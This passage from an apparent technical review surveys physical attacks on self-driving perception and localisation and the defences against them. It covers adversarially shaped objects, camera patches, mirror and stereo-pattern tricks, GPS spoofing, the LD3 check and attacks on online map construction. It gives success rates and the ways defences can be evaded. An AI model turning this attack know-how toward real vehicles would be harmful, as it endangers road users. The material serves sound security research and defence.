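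They placed the objects digitally in 100 recorded driving scenes, seven metres ahead of the car, and tested four combinations of camera and LiDAR models from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. An attack counted as successful only if both models missed the object, because then no rule for choosing between the models would help. The success rate was 100% for cones and benches and at least 91% for a toy car. Random dents of a similar size succeeded only 8% of the time, so the precise shape mattered.

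The physical evidence is less complete. Using LiDAR data from a vehicle on a real road, an older Apollo model detected an ordinary 75-centimetre cube in 84 of 99 scans, but a specially shaped one in only 1 of 108. The researchers tested the camera and LiDAR together only on a miniature road, where both missed a small printed cone at 18 of 20 positions. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit a full-size version of that cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none.

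Cao and colleagues did not test the whole attack on a real self-driving car, and they assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the perception models. With the best defence they tried, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. They suggest adding radar or sensors at other positions, but warn that an object's shape affects radar too.

### Camera patches against fused models

Cheng and colleagues attacked six fusion models with printed patterns that changed the camera image but not the LiDAR data. Their program first mapped which parts of the image most influenced each model. Four models were sensitive to the attack only on objects, while the other two, both versions of a design called BEVFusion, were also sensitive on the road and background.

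A patch on an object lowered its average detection score across the six models from 0.728 to 0.156, a drop of about 79%. A camera-only model's score dropped by 90%, so the LiDAR data helped only a little.

A patch on the road substantially affected only the two BEVFusion models, which combine camera and LiDAR data. On a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, one fell from 0.824 to 0.353 and the other from 0.886 to 0.553. The patch barely affected the camera-only model. Adding LiDAR to a camera therefore does not necessarily make a system harder to attack, because the way a model combines the data can create a new weakness.

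These patches hide real objects and do not create phantoms. The physical test was also partly artificial, because the researchers photographed people and a patch on a closed road, then inserted the photographs into 30 recorded scenes that kept their original LiDAR data. The average score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

### A phantom in both sensors

An attacker could also try to make the camera and the LiDAR report the same false object. Khan and Hasan simulated the result of such an attack in *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026). They inserted pictures of cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded scenes, with clusters of LiDAR points at matching positions. The perception model accepted 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5% overall.

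This figure is for an attacker who has already deceived both sensors, which is the hardest part. On a real road, with the car moving, the two false signals would have to match in position and arrive within about a tenth of a second of each other. Khan and Hasan did not build the physical attack, and they acknowledge that their simulation leaves out effects such as ambient light and surface reflectivity.

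It is also unclear how much the false picture contributed to the 85.5% figure. The model used PointPillars, a detector originally designed for LiDAR data alone, so realistic clusters of points might have fooled it even without the false picture.

The false pedestrians that were accepted had a median score of 0.56, just above the limit of 0.5. Raising the limit to 0.56 would roughly halve the attack's success rate for pedestrians, but it could also make the car miss real people with similar scores.

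### What mirrors do to a consistency check

LiDAR can report a false object without any forged signal. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, studied how mirrors redirect a car's own laser pulses. A mirror can send a pulse to an object off to one side and then return the reflection to the car. LiDAR assumes that light travels in a straight line, so it reports

measured distance = distance to mirror + distance from mirror to object

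If a mirror 8 metres away reflects a LiDAR pulse onto an object 4 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR places the object 12 metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be only empty space. A mirror can also make a real obstacle disappear from the scan by directing pulses away from it.

Yahia and colleagues tested the effect outdoors on a vehicle running Autoware. The false points disturbed the vehicle's map of free and occupied space and triggered emergency braking. The pulses were genuine, so a check for forged laser signals would not have rejected them.

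This result is a reason not to always trust LiDAR over the camera. If a mirror hides a traffic cone from the LiDAR but not from the camera, a system that did so would discard the camera's correct detection. Smooth surfaces such as windows, glossy cars and wet roads can cause similar errors without an attacker.

Requiring both sensors to agree does not fully solve the problem either, because they could agree on an object that is not there. A camera facing the mirror would record the same object's reflection, and a flat mirror makes that reflection appear at the position the LiDAR reports. This follows from the optics, but a real system might recognise the mirror's frame or notice that the object disappears when the car moves.

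### Striped patterns and stereo depth

A pair of cameras can measure depth without LiDAR, which might expose a flat phantom at lower cost. The software finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted between them:

depth = focal length × distance between the cameras / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a shift of 12 pixels means the point is 10 metres away.

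Repeating patterns make this match ambiguous. If stripes on the object repeat every 4 pixels in the image, shifts of 8, 12 and 16 pixels can all look correct. These shifts correspond to depths of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres, so the software may calculate the wrong depth.

In September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can exploit this ambiguity with simple patterns. They tested conventional matching algorithms, neural networks, a model that combines stereo cameras with LiDAR, and two commercial stereo cameras. With one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

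The researchers also projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In a real driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving system. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

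*DoubleStar* (2021) describes an earlier attack on stereo cameras that uses two bright lights. A different light is more prominent in each camera, which can make the software match the two as a single nearby object. The newer attack needs only a pattern on a surface, and ordinary striped fences can cause the same kind of error.

Not every repeating pattern works. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a patch with a simple repeated design, and the system estimated its distance at 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how the cameras sample and align their pixels, so the pattern's spacing probably has to suit the camera and the distance.

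The researchers found existing defences ineffective and developed one that uses the similarity scores the software calculates when it matches the images. If several shifts score almost equally well, a repeating pattern is a likely cause, and the conventional algorithm can then avoid choosing a wrong depth. The researchers also modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the approach in simulation and with a real vehicle.

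When the images alone are not enough to determine which depth is right, the car needs another measurement. LiDAR and radar can provide one because neither relies on matching patterns between two images.

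## Can a stored map overrule a false lane?

A stored map can expose a false lane line made of either light or paint, because it shows where the lane ran before anyone added the line. LiDAR can expose only the kind made of light. But the map helps only if the car knows exactly where it is and the road has not changed since the survey.

### Comparing the detected lane with the map

The check has four steps:

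1. The car estimates its position and heading.
2. The software looks up the lane lines stored for that position and calculates where they should appear in the camera image.
3. It measures the sideways gap between each detected line and the mapped one, in metres on the road.
4. It divides the gap by the error it would normally expect:

score = gap / √(detection error² + localisation error²)

The two errors are standard deviations, which describe how far the estimates typically are from the true values. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that the map is exact.

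Suppose a false line lies one metre inside the mapped left-hand line. If detection and localisation each have an error of 0.1 metres, the expected error in the gap is 0.14 metres. The score, which is the gap divided by its expected error, is then about 7, and chance almost never produces a score that high. If the localisation error is 2 metres, the score is only 0.5. The car may have misjudged its own position, so the check can't show whether the line is false.

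The software also needs a threshold. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely used version of this test, the chi-squared test. It squares the score and usually rejects a measurement above 3.841, which corresponds to a score of 1.96. If the errors follow a bell curve, a correct line would fail 5% of the time, or once a second at 20 checks a second. With a threshold score of 5, it would fail about once in 24 hours of driving. The table shows the drawback of the higher threshold, for a detection error of 0.1 metres.

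| Localisation error | Score of a false line 1 m away | Smallest gap that scores 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7.1 | 0.7 m |
| 0.3 m | 3.2 | 1.6 m |
| 1 m | 1.0 | 5.0 m |
| 2 m | 0.5 | 10 m |

A localisation error of one metre could make the check miss a shift of a whole 3.6-metre lane. Averaging over many frames would not help much, because a position error usually lasts from one frame to the next.

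A heading error of half a degree also lowers the score in the first row, from 7.1 to about 4.5, because it moves the mapped line 17 centimetres sideways at a distance of 20 metres. The comparison is therefore most reliable close to the car, where the driver has the least time to react.

The check also fails if the car uses the lane lines to work out its position, because a false line would then shift both sides of the comparison. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, tested two programs that find a car's position by matching LiDAR scans to a map. They erased the lane markings from recorded scans, or moved them sideways by half a lane. The average position error stayed between 6 and 8 centimetres in every case. The researchers suggest that such programs rely more on buildings, roadside layout and signs than on lane markings.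 Localisation that matches camera images of lane markings would still depend on those markings.

### Which cars have a map to check against

Level 4 systems depend most on detailed maps. Waymo maps an area before its robotaxis carry passengers there. The version of Baidu's Apollo that Shen and colleagues used relied on the map for more than a consistency check. It kept the car in its lane by comparing the car's estimated position with the map, and used a lane detector only to calibrate the cameras, so the slanting false line would not have affected the car's steering.

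Driver-assistance systems differ more in their use of stored maps. GM restricts its hands-free Super Cruise system to roads it has mapped. Tesla has rejected HD maps for Autopilot because it considers them impossible to scale. Openpilot plans its path from camera images. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* lists Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto among the companies that have adopted online map construction, in which the car builds a local map as it drives.

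A car with a detailed map may use it only to plan a route or slow down for a bend, not to check the camera. A car with only ordinary satellite positioning, which is often wrong by several metres, would be in the bottom row of the table even with a perfect map.

### When the map is wrong

Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, used drives by a self-driving fleet in six North American cities to measure how often maps go out of date. In Pittsburgh, lanes or pedestrian crossings changed within five months in about 7 of every 1,000 street squares measuring 30 by 30 metres. In Palo Alto, they changed in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

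At any given moment, the chance that the fleet was in a changed square was about 0.0055%. A car that enters a new square every 30 metres would therefore enter an outdated one about every 540 kilometres, or roughly every three days for a taxi covering 200 kilometres a day. Deliberate false lanes are presumably far rarer, so when a well-localised car finds a real conflict between the camera and the map, the most likely explanation is that the road has changed.

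The true rate of conflicts must be higher still, because Lambert and Hays mostly left out roadworks and other temporary changes, which they describe as much more common. They suggest that cars recognise temporary lanes from the cones and barriers around them.

They also trained neural networks to compare the camera image with a picture of the mapped lanes. Their best network recognised 72% of real changes in view, but also reported a change in 26% of unchanged scenes. Its average accuracy was 84% on artificial changes, such as a deleted line, and 73% on real ones. The researchers consider this too inaccurate for use in a car, even though they assumed that the car knew its exact position.

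An outdated map can also confirm a mistake. After a road crew moves a lane, traces of the old paint may still be visible in low sun. If the detector follows the old lines, they will match the outdated map. The check can't run on an unmapped road.

### What the car can do about a conflict

The car has to respond before it knows which source is wrong. The table compares five responses in the two most important cases.

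| Response | False line, correct map | Real lane moved, outdated map |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the map | Car stays in its lane | Car may enter a closed or oncoming lane |
| Follow the camera | Car follows the false line | Car follows the new lane |
| Slow down and keep checking | Car gains time | Car gains time |
| Hand over to the driver | Safe if the driver is ready | Safe if the driver is ready |
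| Stop in the lane | Car may be hit from behind | Car may be hit from behind |

Following either source blindly is risky. The rule that kept Wong and colleagues' simulated car on course worked like the one in the first row, but it relied on correct position data.

When the map and the camera disagree, slowing down is usually the best first response, because it gives the car time to look for cones, road edges and the movement of other traffic. Slowing down does not settle the conflict by itself, though. A Level 2 car can then hand over to the driver, but a Level 4 car has to settle the conflict alone or stop.

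*Mind the map!* (2023) describes a less drastic alternative: a network starts with an old map and corrects it with sensor data. To imitate badly outdated maps, the researchers deleted half of the lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, added some false crossings and slightly warped the rest. In another test, they left the map correct half of the time. This reflects real driving, where the car has no advance information about whether its map is still right. But a network that readily corrects an old map might also treat a false line as a correction. The tests changed only the map and did not include attacks on the camera.

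### An attack on the car's position

The gap between the detected and mapped lanes can also come from an error in the car's estimated position. If the estimate wrongly places the car too far to the right, the car will steer left, even when its map and camera are both correct.

FusionRipper, the attack in *Drift with Devil*, causes this error with forged satellite signals. Its main target was Apollo's localisation software, which combines satellite positioning, LiDAR and motion sensors. Combining them usually limits the error. Even with the strongest forged signals Shen and colleagues tried, 71% of attempts moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimetres.

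But the software weights each source by its certainty. When its position estimate was uncertain, it accepted the forged signal and the estimate drifted towards the forged position. It then began to reject the correct LiDAR position as an outlier. FusionRipper waits for such a moment and then increases the error.

The researchers tested attacks of up to two minutes on six recorded drives. With the best settings for each drive, the position error became large enough to take a car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Settings chosen in advance succeeded in 84.2% and 80.7% of attempts, respectively. In a simulator, a car running the complete Apollo system hit a barrier or a sign.

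During such an attack, a map check would raise the same alarm as it would for a false lane, even though the camera had detected the real lane. A car that always followed its map would drive off the road.

### LD3: using the lane to check the position

LD3, the defence that Shen and colleagues proposed in 2023, turns the map check around. It uses the detected lane to test the car's estimated position. The software calculates the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once from the estimated position and the map, and once from the camera. It then adds up the disagreement over time:

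S = max(0, previous S + | map-based distance − camera-based distance | − 0.6)

The distances are in metres, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 0.1. A gap of 0.5 metres never triggers it. A gap of 0.65 metres adds 0.05 at each check and triggers it on the third, while a gap of one metre triggers it immediately. Because S is a running sum, a small error triggers LD3's alarm only if it persists.

After an alarm, the car brakes and tries to stop in its lane. It still has to steer while it brakes, which takes about seven seconds from motorway speed. LD3 combines the two estimates but gives less weight to the one that has recently placed the car further from the lane centre. In simplified form, the added uncertainty of the map-based estimate is

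√(sum of map-based distances / sum of camera-based distances)

The camera-based estimate uses the same fraction, inverted. If the sums are 4 and 1, the uncertainties are 2 and 0.5, and a simple weighted average would give the map-based estimate a fifth of the weight.

LD3 detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks in the researchers' tests without a false alarm. However, the attacks started at different moments of just four recorded drives, and the researchers used the same drives to choose the limits of 0.6 and 0.1. A new road could produce larger gaps even without an attack.

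The recorded drives also seem to make detection look faster than it would be on a real road. The researchers added the false position to the map-based distance, and added the car's resulting movement, in the opposite direction, to the camera-based distance. This counts the same error twice, so a position error of 0.36 metres produces a gap of 0.72 metres between the two, just enough to trigger the alarm. In a real drive, once the car had fully corrected for the false position, the error would appear only in the camera-based distance.

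LD3 also worked in the closed-loop simulations, which do not have this problem. In four scenarios with ten runs each, the car always stopped in its lane, and its largest deviation averaged between 0.43 and 0.69 metres. Without LD3, it left the road or hit something. Detection alone was not enough, because a car that braked after the alarm but kept steering by the false position still ended up across a lane line or hit a kerb or divider.

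A test vehicle the size of a real car gave similar results in a car park, at 2 and 4 metres per second. With LD3, it stopped on average within 5 centimetres of the lane centre, but without LD3 it drifted more than 2 metres before the researchers stopped it. The lane data came from the map and the vehicle's correct position, not from a camera, and the researchers added the false position in software. The test therefore shows that the response works if the lane data are right.

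### What happens to LD3 when the lane is false

An attacker could also use a false lane against LD3 itself. To test this, the researchers applied the lane errors from the dirty road patch to the camera side during the braking phase. The car moved at most 8 centimetres from the lane centre on average and never touched a lane line.

This is good evidence that LD3 protects the steering, but a false lane could still stop the car. A line one metre from the mapped one would trigger the alarm at once and make the car brake needlessly in traffic. The researchers consider stopping in the lane safe as long as the vehicles behind keep their distance.

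The rule for weighting the two estimates also has a weakness, because it assumes that the source placing the car further from the centre is wrong. This assumption suits a position error that grows faster than the car can follow. If the error grew slowly, the car would keep correcting its course, so the false position would stay near the centre and the correct camera would show the larger deviation.

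An attacker who knew LD3's limits could also move the car about 0.7 metres without triggering an alarm, or up to 1.29 metres by exploiting a rare error in the lane detector. Either shift would take a car out of a narrow local lane, according to Sato and colleagues' figures.

The map check relies on the position to test the lane, and LD3 does the reverse. With only these two sources, a conflict shows that one is wrong but not which. If an attacker shifted both in the same direction, there might be no conflict. Shen and colleagues excluded such a double attack because nobody had demonstrated one and it is hard to predict when FusionRipper will succeed.

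A third source could settle the matter if it were accurate enough. The researchers tried predicting the car's position from its steering and acceleration commands. On one drive with many bends, the prediction was off by more than a metre after one second, and it detected attacks little better than guessing. A LiDAR position not yet combined with satellite data would be better, as would the measured edge of the road.

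### Maps that the car builds itself

Online map construction avoids the problem of outdated maps, but it also gives up the independent record that could expose a false scene.

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, presented at the CCS security conference in 2025, traces one weakness of map-construction models to a bias toward symmetrical roads. The researchers tested two models on 100 symmetrical and 100 asymmetrical scenes without any attack. MapTR drew 31 of the asymmetrical roads as symmetrical, and VectorMapNet drew 60 that way. Only about a fifth of the training scenes were asymmetrical, which probably contributed to the bias. The models also use the position of each road edge to help locate the other.

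The attacks use a bright flashlight or a printed patch at the roadside to hide the place where one edge turns away. One version makes a turn disappear from the map, so the planner cannot find a route through it. The other makes the edge appear to turn too early, so the planned path may cross the real edge. The table gives the results for 100 asymmetrical scenes.

| Condition | At least one target unreachable | Planned path crosses the real road edge |
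|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27% | 10% |
| Flashlight, best of the randomly tried positions | 34% | 22% |
| Flashlight, position chosen by the new method | 44% | 27% |
| Patch, position chosen by the new method | 44% | 21% |

The highest figures, 44% and 27%, include failures that also happened without an attack. The attacks themselves added as much as 17 percentage points in each column. For the early turn, a random search for flashlight positions did almost as well as the new method.

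LiDAR reduced the effect but did not remove it. With a third model, GeMap, the flashlight raised the share of scenes with unreachable targets from 19% to 36% when the model used cameras alone, and from 15% to 27% when it also used LiDAR.

The researchers repeated the attacks with a test car at eight real locations. The flashlight made the turn disappear from the map at all eight and the patch at seven, although the model missed one of the turns even without an attack. The early turn was harder to produce; the flashlight succeeded three times and the patch twice. The researchers scored only the map, which the model drew from images taken at one position in each scene, so the tests do not show that the car would have steered wrongly. The effect also fades once the car has passed the light or patch.

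Even a passing vehicle that briefly hid a turn could make the model draw a straight road. A stored map would help, because even a simple navigation map shows the turn.

As a defence, the researchers trained MapTR further on 2,471 asymmetrical scenes. The more varied training data helped but left most of the problem in place. Under the flashlight attack, the share of scenes with unreachable targets fell from 44% to 33%, still above the original 27% without an attack. Under the patch attack, it fell only to 41%. The share of unsafe paths fell from 26% to 21% with the flashlight but rose from 17% to 18% with the patch. The starting rates in this unsafe-path comparison differ slightly from those in the table.

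Researchers are now looking for stronger attacks. *TwinIR* adds a second near-infrared source on the opposite edge when one source is not enough. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses image-generating models to find other weaknesses.

### How a false lane could enter a shared map

Some companies combine the local maps from many cars into one shared map. The CCS researchers warn that a corrupted local map could mislead every car that uses the shared one. They did not test this, and a sensible update process would make such an attack difficult with projected light.

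*High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey, explains that a car's limited view on a single drive can make it report changes that are not there. Combining several drives reduces this risk. If the map service accepts a new line only after ten drives on different days, a line projected for one car on one drive would not be added to the map.

A painted false line would pass this test because many cars would report it in the same place. Once the shared map included the line, the map check would start to confirm it. More reports do not help if they all come from cameras looking at the same paint.

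*CleanMAP* (2025) uses confidence scores to decide which cars' data should update the lane lines in a shared map. These scores can help filter out blurred or badly aligned data, but a crisp false line might still score well. Before accepting a large change, such as a lane that suddenly crosses another, the map service could ask the road authority or send a survey vehicle.

### Messages from the roadside and other cars

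Radio messages could provide some of the missing evidence. Equipment at a roadworks site could broadcast the temporary lane layout, which would explain why the camera and the map disagree. This is the most useful case because roadworks are a common non-malicious cause of such conflicts.

The absence of a message is much weaker evidence. Unless every road crew sends one, a car cannot conclude that an unannounced line is false. Even with a message, the car needs an accurate position to place the announced lanes on the road.

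A digital signature can show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but not that its content is true, so it would not have stopped the false emergency warnings in *PHANTOM*'s simulation. Other cars' reports of lane lines have the same weakness as a shared map, since their cameras may all have recorded the same false line.

The paths that other cars have driven are better evidence, particularly if people were steering. If several cars have just gone straight across the slanting line, it is probably not the edge of the lane. But the reported paths must be accurate enough to tell one lane from the next, and a position error of 2 metres would make them as uninformative as the map check in the bottom row of the first table. There may also be no recent paths to check against on an empty road at night, when a projected line is easiest to produce.
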